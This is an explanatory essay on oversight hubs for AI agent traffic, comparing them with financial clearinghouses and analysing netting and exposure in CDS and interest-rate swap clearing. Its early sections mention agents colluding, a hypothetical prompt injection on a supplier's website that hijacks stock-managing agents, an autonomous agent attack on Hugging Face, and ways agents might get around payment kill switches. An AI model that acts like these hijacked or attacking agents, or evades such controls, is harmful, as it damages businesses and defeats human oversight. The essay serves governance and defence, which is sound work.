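# Competing and linked hubs for routing AI agent traffic

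## What a central hub does, and what changes when there are several

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, paying or delegating tasks, with little human involvement in each step. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from traditional software, which cannot adapt to a loosely worded task. For example, a chatbot can suggest a flight, but an agent can also compare fares, pick one and pay for it.

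Agents also deal with each other. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that has to produce a financial report. It delegates the search for company filings, the extraction of figures and the trend analysis to three other agents. If those agents belong to different firms, each hand-off may involve a price, a deadline and a risk that the work isn't delivered. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a group of agents can do harm, for instance by colluding, that nobody would predict from the properties of its members, and that it is difficult to say who is responsible when so many agents are involved.

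One remedy is an agent hub, a service that handles agents' dealings with each other and can record, check, settle or block them. Tomašev and colleagues propose a market with controlled access to the outside world. Every agent in it would have an identity in a central directory, tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-resistant ledger would record what it did. Automatic circuit breakers would slow down particular agents or, in the worst case, pause all non-essential activity. Chan and colleagues propose a more modest device, the "agent channel", which separates agent traffic from human traffic at a service such as a payments company. If a malicious text began to spread from agent to agent like a computer worm, the company could close the agent channel while its human customers continued to use the service. They also note that a channel will miss most of what agents do if few agents use it.

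Much of this has been proposed but not yet built. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for agents as a growing need and rates the parts that would detect and remedy harm as less mature.

### Visibility and netting

Visibility is how much of a participant's activity, or of a chain of dealings, one observer can see. Without a hub it tends to be poor. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company running an agent can generally see all of the agent's output, while a service the agent uses can see only the part that concerns it. For example, an airline's website records the ticket an agent buys but not the hotel it books.

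*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an autonomous attack that year on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack, so each company held part of the evidence.

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan gives a hypothetical case of the same problem spread over more firms. Several businesses use one AI company's agent to manage their stock, and an attacker hides an instruction on a supplier's website that hijacks all the agents at once. Each business might notice one strange order, but somebody who could see everyone's orders could recognise an attack. Chan suggests pooling anonymised records from different companies, but doubts that companies have enough reason to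 do so unprompted, since customers rarely choose an agent for its effect on the system as a whole.

The other benefit is netting, which means offsetting debts against each other so that only the difference has to be paid. Netting comes from finance, and proposals for governing agents focus on visibility and control and contain little about it. It may still matter for agents. Munday (2026), in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, expects them to make more payments than people do, faster and for smaller sums, and netting is well suited to reducing many small debts among many parties.

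### Denton's proposal

The best-developed argument for using payments in this way is *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), published in September 2025 on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. Peter Denton works in the Bank's Payments Operations Division, but the post gives his personal view, which is not necessarily the Bank's.

Denton starts with advanced computer chips, which governments can regulate because they are countable, easy to detect, possible to withhold and made by a few companies. But controlling chips mainly gives governments control over the training of a model. Once a model exists, much of its power depends on the tools it can use, and money is an unusually general tool. An agent with a budget can hire people, advertise, or rent computers to run more copies of itself.

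Denton argues that payments have the same convenient properties as chips. They can be measured, and they pass through a small number of firms that can detect and refuse them. The political scientists Farrell and Newman have written about how the owners of such central points gain the power to watch a flow and to block it. Rules against money laundering and sanctions evasion already rely on both powers. If agents come to depend on Visa, the bank messaging network SWIFT or the payments company Stripe, cutting off their access could work as a "kill switch".

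The post lists five possible rules:

- registration of every wallet that an agent controls
- tighter management of the software interfaces through which agents reach payment services
- limits on the purpose, number or value of an agent's payments
- flagging of unusual payments for somebody to examine
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations

Governments could relax all of them later if the fears proved overblown, which Denton counts as a large advantage.

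Denton gives three reasons to doubt that agents could use cryptocurrency to get around the regulated system. First, most hiring and procurement still takes place within that system, though Denton notes that this may change. Second, an agent that holds crypto still has to change it into ordinary money somewhere, and regulators can watch those places. Third, even networks designed without a centre tend to develop one, in the form of large exchanges and coin issuers.

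The attack on Hugging Face poses a harder problem for the claim that AI systems cannot act at a meaningful scale without access to finance, because breaking into a server requires no purchase. A payment hub can show what agents buy, but it misses much of what else they do.

Denton writes that enforcement can be imperfect as long as the network is centralised enough to create friction for bad behaviour. But Visa, SWIFT and Stripe are separate organisations, and Denton does not work out what happens when one refuses an agent and the agent turns to another. In a May 2026 follow-up on the same blog (also a personal view), Munday found agent payments fragmented, with identity standards and payment protocols that do not work across providers. Anyone who wants a single central hub for agents is therefore likely to start with several.

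### How a clearinghouse works

Finance has long used hubs of this type. A clearinghouse, or central counterparty (CCP), is a firm that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Rehlon and Nixon describe the process in *Central counterparties*, a 2013 Bank of England primer. After two banks agree a trade, the clearinghouse replaces their contract with two new ones, one between itself and each bank, in a step called novation. Neither bank then depends on the other to pay, because the clearinghouse takes on the risk that either one won't. The firms that deal directly with the clearinghouse and post collateral to it are called clearing members.

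A party's exposure is what it would lose, before collateral, if the other side failed to pay. Rehlon and Nixon use three banks to show how a clearinghouse reduces it. Bank A owes Bank C £8 million, Bank C owes Bank B £10 million, and Bank B owes Bank A £6 million. Without a clearinghouse, Bank B would lose £10 million if Bank C collapsed. After novation, all the debts run to or from the clearinghouse, which can combine each bank's debts into one net amount. A pays in £2 million, C pays in £2 million, and B collects £4 million. B's exposure falls from £10 million to £4 million, and £24 million of payments between the banks is replaced by £4 million into the clearinghouse and £4 million out.

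Multilateral netting offsets what one participant owes against what others owe it, across all participants of the same hub. Bilateral netting offsets everything that two parties owe each other, across all their products. The two can conflict, because a hub that handles a single product removes it from the set of products that a pair of firms could otherwise offset. This became a practical concern for credit default swaps after 2008.

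Defaults can still cause losses after netting, so a clearinghouse also collects money in advance. Each member posts margin, which is collateral to cover the loss its position could cause if it failed. Members also pay into a default fund, which covers losses larger than a failed member's margin. When a member fails, the typical clearinghouse first uses that member's margin and its contribution to the fund. It then uses some of its own capital, which gives its owners a reason to be careful. It uses the surviving members' contributions only after that, and many clearinghouses can then call on the survivors for more, usually up to a limit.

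When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the margin it had posted was enough to cover the British clearinghouses' losses. Margin is not always enough, and Rehlon and Nixon list clearinghouses that failed in Paris in 1974, in Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and in Hong Kong after the crash of 1987, when the city's stock and futures exchanges closed for four days.

Designers of agent systems sometimes use "clearinghouse" in a different sense. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) propose a clearinghouse for agent commerce that would weigh the evidence on whether an agent did what it had promised, then instruct other services to release, refund or seize the money. This meets a real need, since a valid payment can still buy the wrong part. But a hub of this sort provides only information and verdicts. It leaves collateral and claims to those other services and does no netting.

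### Why the whole position matters

Visibility is valuable even without netting. Acharya and Bisin (2014), in *Counterparty risk externality*, prove this in a model of a market where firms sell insurance against a bad event. Suppose an insurer has 100 and promises 100 to a customer, who is then fully covered. The insurer then promises another 100 to a second customer, in a contract the first customer never sees. If the bad event happens, the two customers split the insurer's 100, and the first gets only half of the promised protection.

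When nobody can see how much insurance an insurer has sold, the price cannot depend on that amount. The insurer then gains by collecting premiums now and defaulting later, as long as bankruptcy does not cost it too much. Once a central mechanism records all trades and makes them public, customers can offer worse terms to an insurer that has oversold, and the overselling stops. The proof does not depend on how netting works.

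It does require a lot of visibility. Acharya and Bisin find that the right price generally depends on a firm's positions, those of its counterparties, those of their counterparties, and so on down the chain. They accept that this much visibility may be too costly or infeasible in some markets.

The insurance company AIG's situation was close to the one in the model. By the end of June 2008, according to Money and Banking's *Making Markets Safe*, its financial products group had sold protection on $446 billion of credit in separate private deals, mostly without posting collateral. No buyer could see the total. The Federal Reserve had to lend AIG $85 billion.

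A single hub would have recorded that total, but Money and Banking warns that a clearinghouse can become too big to fail. Competing clearinghouses, however, may lower their collateral requirements to win business, and if every country insists on its own, netting and information gathering both become less effective. Splitting traffic across several hubs is called fragmentation, and a small example shows its effects.

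### Three debts under three arrangements

Three firms, A, B and C, have agents that trade with each other. If A owes B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes A 100, each firm's net balance is zero. But without a hub, each firm still has a claim of 100 on another, so total exposure is 300. Bilateral netting cannot reduce this, because no two firms owe each other.

With one hub, each firm owes the hub 100 after novation and the hub owes each firm 100, so all the debts cancel. If A goes bankrupt the next morning, nobody loses anything on these deals. The hub's operator can also see all three debts, recognise that they form a circle, and shut out A's agent if it starts to misbehave.

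**Three unconnected hubs.** Hub 1 handles A's debt to B, Hub 2 handles B's debt to C and Hub 3 handles C's debt to A. Every firm now has to join two hubs. Hub 1 has a claim of 100 on A and owes 100 to B, and nothing on its books offsets either. The other two hubs are in the same position, so the hubs' claims on participants total 300. If each hub requires margin in proportion to its claims, the firms must find collateral against debts of 300, although none of them owes anything on balance. If one hub handled two of the debts and a second hub handled the third, the total would be 200. If A fails, Hub 1 still has to pay B, but the 100 that would have covered the payment is owed to A by Hub 3.

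Each hub can see only one debt. Hub 1 can see what A owes there but not A's claim at Hub 3, so here A looks riskier than it is. But Hub 1's books would look the same if A had run up a further debt of 100 at Hub 3, and A would then be in more trouble than Hub 1 could know, much as AIG was. Even if Hub 1 shuts A out, A can keep dealing at Hub 3.

**Three linked hubs.** An interoperability link lets a member of one clearinghouse trade with a member of another without joining it. Now A belongs only to Hub 1, B only to Hub 2 and C only to Hub 3. Cox, Garvin and Kelly (2013), in *Central Counterparty Links and Clearing System Exposures*, describe how novation replaces one contract with three. When A trades with B, A owes Hub 1, Hub 1 owes Hub 2, and Hub 2 owes B. The clearinghouse operator LCH explains in *CCP Interoperability* that the contract between the hubs arises automatically and on the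 same terms, so each side's books stay balanced.

If all three debts go through the links, every firm nets to zero at its own hub, but the hubs still owe each other. Hub 1 owes Hub 2 100, Hub 2 owes Hub 3 100, and Hub 3 owes Hub 1 100. This is the original circle of debts, still totalling 300, but now between hubs instead of firms. Mägerle and Nellen describe the general trade-off in *Interoperability between central counterparties*: links can reduce exposures between clearinghouses and their participants to the level of a single clearinghouse, but they create new exposures between the clearinghouses. A hub's inter-hub exposure is what it would lose if a linked hub failed. If Hub 3 failed, Hub 1 would lose its claim of 100 and still owe Hub 2 100, which is why linked clearinghouses need collateral from each other.

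Netting between pairs of hubs cannot remove this circle because, as with the three firms, each pair has a debt in only one direction. This problem arises only with three or more hubs. If A and B both belonged to Hub 1 and C to Hub 2, the two hubs would owe each other 100 and could cancel the debts. For larger groups of hubs, Cox and colleagues consider a "meta-CCP", a clearinghouse for clearinghouses, which would clear the circle completely. Its advantage over pairwise netting grows with the number of linked hubs. It would also be a single central hub again, with clearinghouses as its members.

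Links between hubs let each hub see more, but not everything. Hub 1 can see A's whole position and, if A has no other membership, can cut A off completely. It can also see its own contracts with Hub 2 and Hub 3, but not the debt between those two hubs, so no hub can see the full circle.

| Arrangement | Hubs' claims on participants | Hubs' claims on each other | What one hub can see |
|---|---|---|---|
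| One hub | 0 | none | All three debts |
| Three unconnected hubs | 300 | none | One debt |
| Three linked hubs | 0 | 300 | Its own member's whole position and its own contracts with the other two hubs |

Real debts are uneven and seldom form a perfect circle, so these figures are an extreme case. Clearinghouses have split and linked in several large markets over the past two decades. Those cases involve real positions, so they can be used to test how much of a single hub's netting and visibility remains when traffic divides among several hubs, and whether links between the hubs restore enough of it to justify the risk that the hubs then pose to each other.

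## Credit default swaps after 2008: how separate clearinghouses can raise exposure

The private deals that brought AIG down in 2008 were mostly credit default swaps (CDS). In a CDS, the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller pays out if a named borrower defaults, much like insurance on a bond. Dealers traded these contracts directly with each other, so each depended on the other to pay.

Regulators wanted a clearinghouse to take over that risk. In November 2008 this was the top near-term priority of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brings together the heads of the main US financial regulators. In its announcement, quoted in Mortgage News Daily's *Fed, SEC, CFTC and Treasury Department to Establish CDS Clearing House*, the group said a clearinghouse would have the immediate benefit of reducing systemic risk from firms' exposures to each other. It also hoped the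 market would become more transparent.

The regulators were in a hurry and did not insist on a single clearinghouse. The New York Fed (2008) invited four rival groups to a meeting on 10 October: Eurex, NYSE Euronext, CME Group with the investment firm Citadel, and IntercontinentalExchange (ICE) with The Clearing Corporation. It endorsed none of them. Three weeks later, it published a statement of priorities expressing the hope that "one or more" would open in November or December.

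In a parallel effort, the European Commission obtained a commitment from the major dealers to start clearing CDS on European borrowers by the end of July 2009 (European Commission, 2010). By then, ICE and Eurex both had approval to clear them in Europe, and the Commission expected a third clearinghouse, LCH.Clearnet SA, to follow.

Duffie and Zhu (2009) drafted *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* in February and March of that year. They had by then counted two clearinghouse proposals based in the United States and five in Europe, and the number worried them. They claim that a clearinghouse for a single product can raise total exposure, because it breaks up bilateral netting. They also claim that several clearinghouses always leave at least as much exposure as one clearinghouse that handles the same trades. Later researchers have qualified the first claim a good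 deal, but the second has held up.

Duffie also doubted that clearing would do much for transparency. In *Credit Default Swap Clearing Plan Won't Work*, an April 2009 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he pointed out that most information about the swaps would stay confidential even after clearing. A clearinghouse can handle only standard contracts, and most of AIG's were not standard, so a CDS clearinghouse would have missed most of the positions that made regulators want one.

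### How clearing one product can raise exposure

Duffie and Zhu illustrate the problem with two dealers. Dealer A has a $100 million claim on Dealer B from CDS, and B has a $150 million claim on A from interest-rate swaps, in which the parties exchange fixed for variable interest payments. Under bilateral netting the claims offset each other, so B would lose only $50 million if A failed.

Now suppose the dealers move their CDS to a clearinghouse that handles nothing else. A's $100 million claim is then against the clearinghouse, so it no longer reduces what A owes B. If A failed, B would lose $150 million before collateral, three times what it would have lost without clearing.

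By contrast, a single hub completely cancelled the circle of three debts in the previous section. Real markets contain both patterns. A clearinghouse for one product reduces exposure by netting across participants, but raises it by removing that product from the netting between each pair. The reduction grows with the number of participants, and the increase matters more when they also trade many other products.

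### The condition for one clearinghouse to help

To compare the gain with the loss, Duffie and Zhu consider N participants who all trade K classes of product with each other, such as CDS, interest-rate swaps and currency contracts. X is the amount that one participant will owe another on one class at some future date, and it is negative if the debt runs the other way.

Nobody knows X in advance, so Duffie and Zhu treat it as a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In the simplest version, the draws for different classes and different pairs of participants are independent and have the same σ.

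A participant loses money from another's failure only if the other owes it something. Its exposure is therefore max(X, 0), meaning X when X is positive and zero otherwise. If X is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the expected (average) exposure is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s.

The standard deviation of a sum of K independent draws is σ√K. It grows more slowly than K because positive and negative amounts partly cancel, which represents netting. With four classes, for example, a pair's combined exposure is twice its exposure on one class.

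Without a clearinghouse, each participant nets all K classes with each of N−1 others. Its total expected exposure is

(N−1) × σ√K / √(2π).

Suppose a clearinghouse takes over one class. The participant now has K−1 classes left to net with each of the others, and a single position at the clearinghouse that combines its N−1 trades in the class that moved. The total becomes

[(N−1) × σ√(K−1) + σ√(N−1)] / √(2π).

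The clearinghouse reduces exposure if the new total is smaller. Cancelling the common factors and dividing by N−1 gives

√K − √(K−1) > 1/√(N−1).

The left side is the benefit that the class was providing in bilateral netting, and it shrinks as K grows. Because √K − √(K−1) equals 1/(√K + √(K−1)), the same condition is

√K + √(K−1) < √(N−1).

Moving √K to the right and squaring both sides leaves

K < N² / (4(N−1)).

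With two classes, the minimum is seven participants, because six give 36/20, or 1.8, and seven give 49/24, or about 2.04. With four classes, the minimum is 15, because 14 participants give 3.77 and 15 give 4.02. For large markets the right side is close to N/4, so a dedicated clearinghouse needs roughly four participants for every class of product they trade.

Near the threshold, the difference in exposure can be small. With ten dealers and four classes, each dealer's exposure without clearing is 9 × √4 = 18, leaving out the common factor σ/√(2π). Moving one class to a clearinghouse raises it to 9 × √3 + √9, or about 18.6, an increase of 3%. If the market had only one class, no bilateral netting would be lost, and a clearinghouse would always reduce exposure with more than two participants.

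Real classes differ in size and risk, so Duffie and Zhu also derive a version of the condition that allows for this. Let R be the expected exposure between two dealers on the class up for clearing, divided by their expected exposure on all other classes combined. Clearing that class reduces total exposure only if

R > 2√(N−1) / (N−2).

Eight dealers were working with ICE on its clearinghouse when Duffie and Zhu wrote the draft. With eight dealers, the threshold is CDS exposure equal to 88% of the exposure on everything else. It falls to 66% with 12 dealers and 41.7% with 26. Duffie and Zhu thought it difficult to argue that CDS exposure reached even 41.7%. Dealers had also cut CDS exposures to about half their mid-2008 level by cancelling contracts that offset each other, which left less exposure for a clearinghouse to reduce.

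### Why several clearinghouses never beat one

The claim that separate clearinghouses can raise exposure needs far fewer assumptions. Suppose the clearinghouse for CDS owes a dealer 100, and the dealer owes 80 to a separate clearinghouse for interest-rate swaps. The dealer's exposure is 100, because it still has to pay the 80 if the CDS clearinghouse fails. A joint clearinghouse would net the two debts and owe the dealer only 20. If the dealer fails instead, the interest-rate clearinghouse has a claim of 80 on it, while a joint clearinghouse would have no claim.

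To prove the general case, let Y₁, Y₂ and so on up to Y_C be one participant's net positions at C separate clearinghouses. A joint clearinghouse would combine them into one position, Y₁ + … + Y_C. The function max(y, 0) is convex: its graph is flat up to zero and then slopes upward, so it never bends downward. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Applied to the C positions, and multiplied through by C, it gives

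max(Y₁ + … + Y_C, 0) ≤ max(Y₁, 0) + … + max(Y_C, 0).

A participant can offset what it owes one clearinghouse against what another owes it only if the two are combined. Combining them leaves exposure unchanged when all the positions have the same sign, since there is then nothing to offset, and reduces it in every other case.

The inequality holds for each participant and for any set of positions, so it also holds on average. It does not require normal distributions, independent products or participants of equal size. It also applies when rival clearinghouses handle the same product, which was the prospect for CDS in 2009.

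However, it compares separate clearing with joint clearing of the same trades. It gives no reason to think that two clearinghouses are worse than none, or that a market with one clearinghouse should refuse to clear a second product elsewhere.

To find out how much separation costs, Duffie and Zhu's assumptions are needed again. Suppose participants clear C independent and equally risky classes. A participant's position in each class has a standard deviation of σ√(N−1), so C separate clearinghouses give it a total expected exposure of

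C × σ√(N−1) / √(2π).

A joint clearinghouse holds the sum of the C positions. The standard deviation of that sum is σ√(C(N−1)), and the expected exposure is

√C × σ√(N−1) / √(2π).

The ratio of the two is √C, so separation raises exposure to the clearinghouses by 41% when there are two and doubles it when there are four. The same factor applies if C rivals divide a single product into equal, independent parts.

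Separate clearing raises exposure less when one clearinghouse handles most of the risk. If one class has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 1, separate clearing gives 10 + 1 = 11 and joint clearing gives √(100 + 1), or about 10.05, so separation adds only 9%.

The European CDS market began with a more lopsided split. IFR's 2009 article *Clearing the way* reports that ICE Clear Europe had cleared more than €204 billion of index contracts by mid-September, while Eurex, which had opened at about the same time, had cleared €85 million. Eurex cleared so little that the split can hardly have reduced netting. But ICE itself ran separate clearinghouses in the United States and Europe, so a dealer with offsetting positions on the two sides of the Atlantic could still lose the benefit of netting them.

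### The numbers for 12 dealers

In the published version of the paper, Duffie and Zhu (2011) reached both conclusions again, using examples calibrated to major banks' derivatives positions. The formulas above can be applied to a simpler case with 12 dealers and four independent, equally risky classes. A clearinghouse for one class raises each dealer's expected exposure about 2% above its level without clearing. If two rival clearinghouses divide that class into equal, independent parts, exposure is about 8% above that level.

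If clearinghouses clear all four classes, exposure falls to 0.60 of its original level with a separate clearinghouse for each class and to 0.30 with a joint one, a ratio of √4 = 2. Separate clearinghouses therefore achieve less than three-fifths of the reduction that a joint one would.

Duffie and Zhu had warned in their draft that the model was too simple to give reliable magnitudes, and an increase of 2% could easily disappear under other assumptions. The claim that a first clearinghouse raises exposure is therefore less certain than the comparison of separate and joint clearing, where the inequality determines the direction of the difference and only its size is in doubt.

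### Products with different levels of risk

Cont and Kokholm (2013) challenge this point in *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*. They start from the market value of contracts outstanding in June 2010, about $17.5 trillion for interest-rate derivatives and $1.7 trillion for CDS. If every dollar of value carries the same risk, R is about 9%, and a CDS clearinghouse needs at least 461 members to reduce exposure, far more than any clearinghouse had.

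But a dollar of CDS tends to be riskier than a dollar of interest-rate swaps. If it is three times as risky, the minimum falls to 54 members. A correlation of 10% between exposures on different products lowers it further, to 17. With this correlation, positions between two dealers in different products tend to gain or lose value together, so they offset each other less often. Moving one product to a clearinghouse therefore reduces the benefit of bilateral netting by less.

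Cont and Kokholm then used the positions of the ten largest US derivatives dealers in March 2009 and added ten identical European ones. From price movements between July 2007 and July 2009, they estimated that CDS were about two and a half times as risky per dollar of contract size as interest-rate swaps. This estimate may be high because it comes from an index of high-volatility borrowers during a financial crisis. They assumed that clearinghouses would clear 90% of interest-rate swaps and 85% of CDS, in line with targets that dealers had given the New York Fed. The table shows total expected exposure as a share of its level without clearing.

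| Arrangement | No correlation between products | Correlation of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for interest-rate swaps only | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Clearinghouse for CDS only | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Separate clearinghouses for each | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Joint clearinghouse for both | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Cont and Kokholm conclude that clearing reduces exposure in practice, contrary to how some people had read Duffie and Zhu. Their figures support this for interest-rate swaps, which made up most of the market. But a clearinghouse for CDS alone makes almost no difference on average, and they call its effect debatable. Once interest-rate swaps have a clearinghouse, however, adding CDS clearing lowers exposure from 0.74 to 0.64, even if a separate firm does it.

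The effect on individual dealers also differed from the averages. A clearinghouse for CDS alone would have reduced the exposure of HSBC's US business, which held a lot of CDS for its size, by 18%, but raised Bank of America's by 4%.

Cont and Kokholm weaken, but do not refute, the claim that introducing a first clearinghouse can raise exposure. They confirm that several clearinghouses are worse than one, since a joint clearinghouse produces the lowest exposure in every version of their calculation. The results hardly change when they replace the normal distribution for credit default swaps with one that produces more extreme losses.

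If interest-rate swaps already have a clearinghouse, clearing CDS in a separate one reduces exposure by 10 points, and clearing both in the same one reduces it by another 8. On measures that focus on the worst 1% of outcomes, a joint clearinghouse reduces exposure by only one or two points more than separate ones for most dealers. A regulator who could get separate clearinghouses quickly, or a joint one only after years of negotiation, might reasonably choose the separate ones.

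### Markets with a few very connected members

Duffie and Zhu assume that every participant trades with every other. In most financial markets, a few large dealers trade with almost everyone, while other firms have only a handful of partners. *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?* (Garratt and Zimmerman, 2015) reworks the model to allow for this pattern.

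They write S for a participant's number of trading partners and let it vary from one participant to another. A clearinghouse for one class then reduces average exposure only if

√K + √(K−1) < E[S] / E[√S],

where E stands for the average across participants. If everybody has N−1 partners, the right side is √(N−1) and Duffie and Zhu's condition returns.

Garratt and Zimmerman apply this to a "scale-free" network, which grows as newcomers connect to members that already have many links. In their version, the market starts with three firms that all trade with each other. Each newcomer picks an existing trading link at random and connects to the firms at both ends. A firm with many links is more likely to be at one end of the link picked, so it tends to gain more links.

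The right side of the condition never rises above about 2.17, however many firms join. With only two classes of product, the left side is already √2 + 1, or about 2.41, so a clearinghouse for one class always raises average exposure in this network unless the firms trade only that class.

Garratt and Zimmerman attribute this to the market's reliance on a few key members, but their formula suggests that the main obstacle is how few partners most firms have. The average firm has about four trading partners, no matter how large the network gets, so its position at the clearinghouse combines very few trades. Some very large dealers make up for a little of that, since the right side would be even lower, at √4 = 2, if every firm had exactly four partners.

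The result is less stark for a "core-periphery" network, in which a core of firms all trade with each other and the rest trade only with some of the core. Garratt and Zimmerman put about a tenth of the firms in the core and gave each outside firm a 10% chance of trading with any particular core firm. With two or more classes of product, a clearinghouse for one of them could reduce average exposure only in networks of more than 93 firms. Above that size, its benefits kept growing as the network grew, as in Duffie and Zhu's model.

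Garratt and Zimmerman cite an estimate that the global derivatives network had 204 firms at the end of 2009. That would be large enough in the core-periphery case, but they note that the network's links were spread as unevenly as in the networks where clearing does badly. Market size is therefore a poor guide to how much netting a clearinghouse can offer, unless one also knows how many partners its typical member has.

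In large scale-free networks, clearing one class raises average exposure but reduces the variance, which measures how widely exposures spread around the average. A firm or regulator that fears extreme outcomes may accept a somewhat higher average in exchange for this lower variance. Garratt and Zimmerman suggest that regulators might for this reason require clearing that dealers had not set up themselves, if dealers care less about extreme outcomes than society does.

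This work strengthens the claim that introducing a first clearinghouse can raise exposure. It does not affect the result that several clearinghouses create at least as much exposure as one, because that result holds for each firm separately, whoever its trading partners are.

### Common shocks and shared losses

Duffie and Zhu's model assumes that gains and losses on different trades are independent, so a dealer that trades with many others will probably have some gains to net against its losses. But a recession or a stock market crash moves many contracts at once. *Pitfalls of Central Clearing in the Presence of Systematic Risk* (Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky Sherman, 2019) adds a common shock of this kind to the model.

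Kubitza and colleagues first consider a "directional" trader, whose trades all gain or lose together when the common shock arrives, such as an insurer that only buys protection against defaults. With ten classes of product and no common shock, one clearinghouse needs at least 39 participants before it reduces the trader's exposure, in line with the formula above. When they set the correlation between contract returns and the shock at 0.43, which they estimated from CDS indices and the US stock market, the minimum rose to 121. The 16 largest dealers in Europe accounted for more than half of Europe's interest-rate derivatives, so 121 participants of similar weight would be hard to find.

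Adding participants does little to reduce a directional trader's exposure, because its positions with all of them move in the same direction. In an extreme market event, clearing one class of derivatives increases the trader's exposure however many participants there are.

A common shock makes clearing more attractive to a dealer with a "flat" portfolio, one whose purchases and sales roughly balance. The dealer's gains on contracts with some counterparties roughly match its losses on contracts with others, and only a clearinghouse can offset the two. In an extreme event, a flat dealer benefits from clearing even if it has just two counterparties.

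The same economists developed this distinction in *Loss sharing in central clearinghouses*, using the ratio of a firm's net position to its gross position. A firm that has bought 100 of a contract and sold 80 has a net position of 20 and a gross position of 180, so its ratio is about 0.11. A purely directional firm has a ratio of 1. Without common shocks, their result simplifies to the condition that clearing one class reduces a firm's exposure if

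net-to-gross ratio < √K − √(K−1).

With two classes, the ratio has to be below about 0.41. Duffie and Zhu's condition has the same right side, but its left side is 1/√(N−1) instead of the ratio. For seven participants that is 0.408, which is why seven were just enough. In their model, a large number of participants helps only because random trades with many partners tend to balance. A firm can therefore gain from a small clearinghouse if its trades balance, and it gets little from a large one if they don't.

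Kubitza and colleagues also look at how losses are shared after a default. Duffie and Zhu measure a participant's exposure as if all its counterparties failed, which leaves nobody else to share the losses. More often one or two members fail, and the survivors have to cover the losses that the failed members' margin does not. In September 2018, for example, a single trader's default at the Swedish clearinghouse Nasdaq Clearing left €107 million in losses for the surviving members to share.

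A member can therefore lose money on the default of a firm it never traded with. In the calibrated 2019 model, Kubitza and colleagues found that clearing with loss sharing did not reduce counterparty risk for any participant, even flat dealers, in more than 80% of market conditions. Like insurance, it helped mainly those who would otherwise have suffered a very large loss. Some participants were also worse off in extreme events, even when a single clearinghouse handled every product.

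Combining clearinghouses reduces the exposures they have to manage, but it does not necessarily make every member safer than it would be with no clearing at all. A member's share of the losses depends on the clearinghouse's rules as well as its netting.

Most clearinghouses share losses roughly in proportion to members' net risk, which favours flat dealers. Kubitza and colleagues show that a rule that also counted gross positions could spread the benefits evenly without changing their total. But a for-profit clearinghouse may prefer the current rule, because flat dealers gain the most from it and will pay the highest fees. In their model, it can be profitable to attract only those dealers and leave directional firms to trade outside, so a market can remain fragmented even with only one clearinghouse.

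### Knock-on defaults and the danger of concentration

Expected exposure measures what firms would lose if others failed, but not how one failure can cause another. If A cannot pay B, B may be unable to pay C. A clearinghouse with plenty of margin could stop such a chain, while one with too little could spread the losses to all its members at once. Duffie and Zhu acknowledge that their model does not show which would happen.

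The calculations also treat a dollar owed by a clearinghouse as no safer than a dollar owed by a dealer. A clearinghouse should be less likely to fail, since it collects margin and has a default fund. In the earlier example of ten dealers and four products, treating its debts as about 20% less risky than a dealer's cancels the 3% increase in exposure. But a clearinghouse's failure would do far more damage than the failure of one dealer.

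Clearing concentrates exposure even when it reduces the total. With ten dealers and five equally risky products, a dealer's expected exposure to a clearinghouse for one product is 34% larger than its exposure to any single dealer was before clearing. With 20 dealers, it is almost twice as large. A joint clearinghouse for several products concentrates exposure further, and Cont and Kokholm add that it would need more sophisticated risk management because the products behave differently. They conclude that expected exposure alone is not enough to decide how many clearinghouses a market should have.

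By the √C result, clearing four independent and equally risky products through separate clearinghouses doubles a participant's total exposure compared with a joint clearinghouse. But that total is spread over four clearinghouses, so the participant's exposure to each is half what it would be to a joint one. Compared with the failure of a joint clearinghouse, the participant would lose half as much if only one of the four failed and twice as much if a common shock brought down all four.

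## Dollar interest-rate swaps in London and Chicago: the cost of two unconnected clearinghouses

The calculations for credit default swaps measure what firms stand to lose in a default. Splitting a market between clearinghouses also costs money on ordinary days, because each clearinghouse requires its own margin. The best evidence comes from dollar interest-rate swaps, which both LCH in London and CME in Chicago clear. For much of the past decade, the price of identical contracts has depended on which clearinghouse clears them.

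The buyer of an interest-rate swap pays a fixed rate, which is the swap's price, and receives a variable rate. Both rates apply to an agreed sum called the notional.

LCH started clearing dollar interest-rate swaps in 1999. By June 2009 it cleared about 40% of all privately traded interest-rate derivatives by notional, but only for dealers that were its members, according to Patel's *Central Clearing Mandates and Market Power* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2026). That year the G20 governments agreed to move most standard derivatives into clearinghouses, so many asset managers and smaller banks would soon need one too. American firms had to use a clearinghouse authorised by US regulators, and some preferred one in the United States to one in London. CME, which already cleared interest-rate futures, entered the market in 2010. Clearing became compulsory for many US swap users in March 2013.

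### A dealer that posts margin twice

Suppose a US bank has made fixed-rate mortgage loans and would lose money if interest rates rose. To protect itself, it buys a ten-year swap on $100 million from a dealer, and CME clears the trade. The dealer doesn't want to bet on interest rates, so it buys the same swap from a foreign investor, and LCH clears that trade. When rates change, the dealer's loss on one swap matches its gain on the other.

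At a single clearinghouse, the two swaps would cancel and the dealer would post no margin. With two clearinghouses, the dealer has to post margin at both, because neither could use its gain at the other to cover a default. Any given move in interest rates can cause a loss at only one of the clearinghouses, but nobody knows in advance which one.

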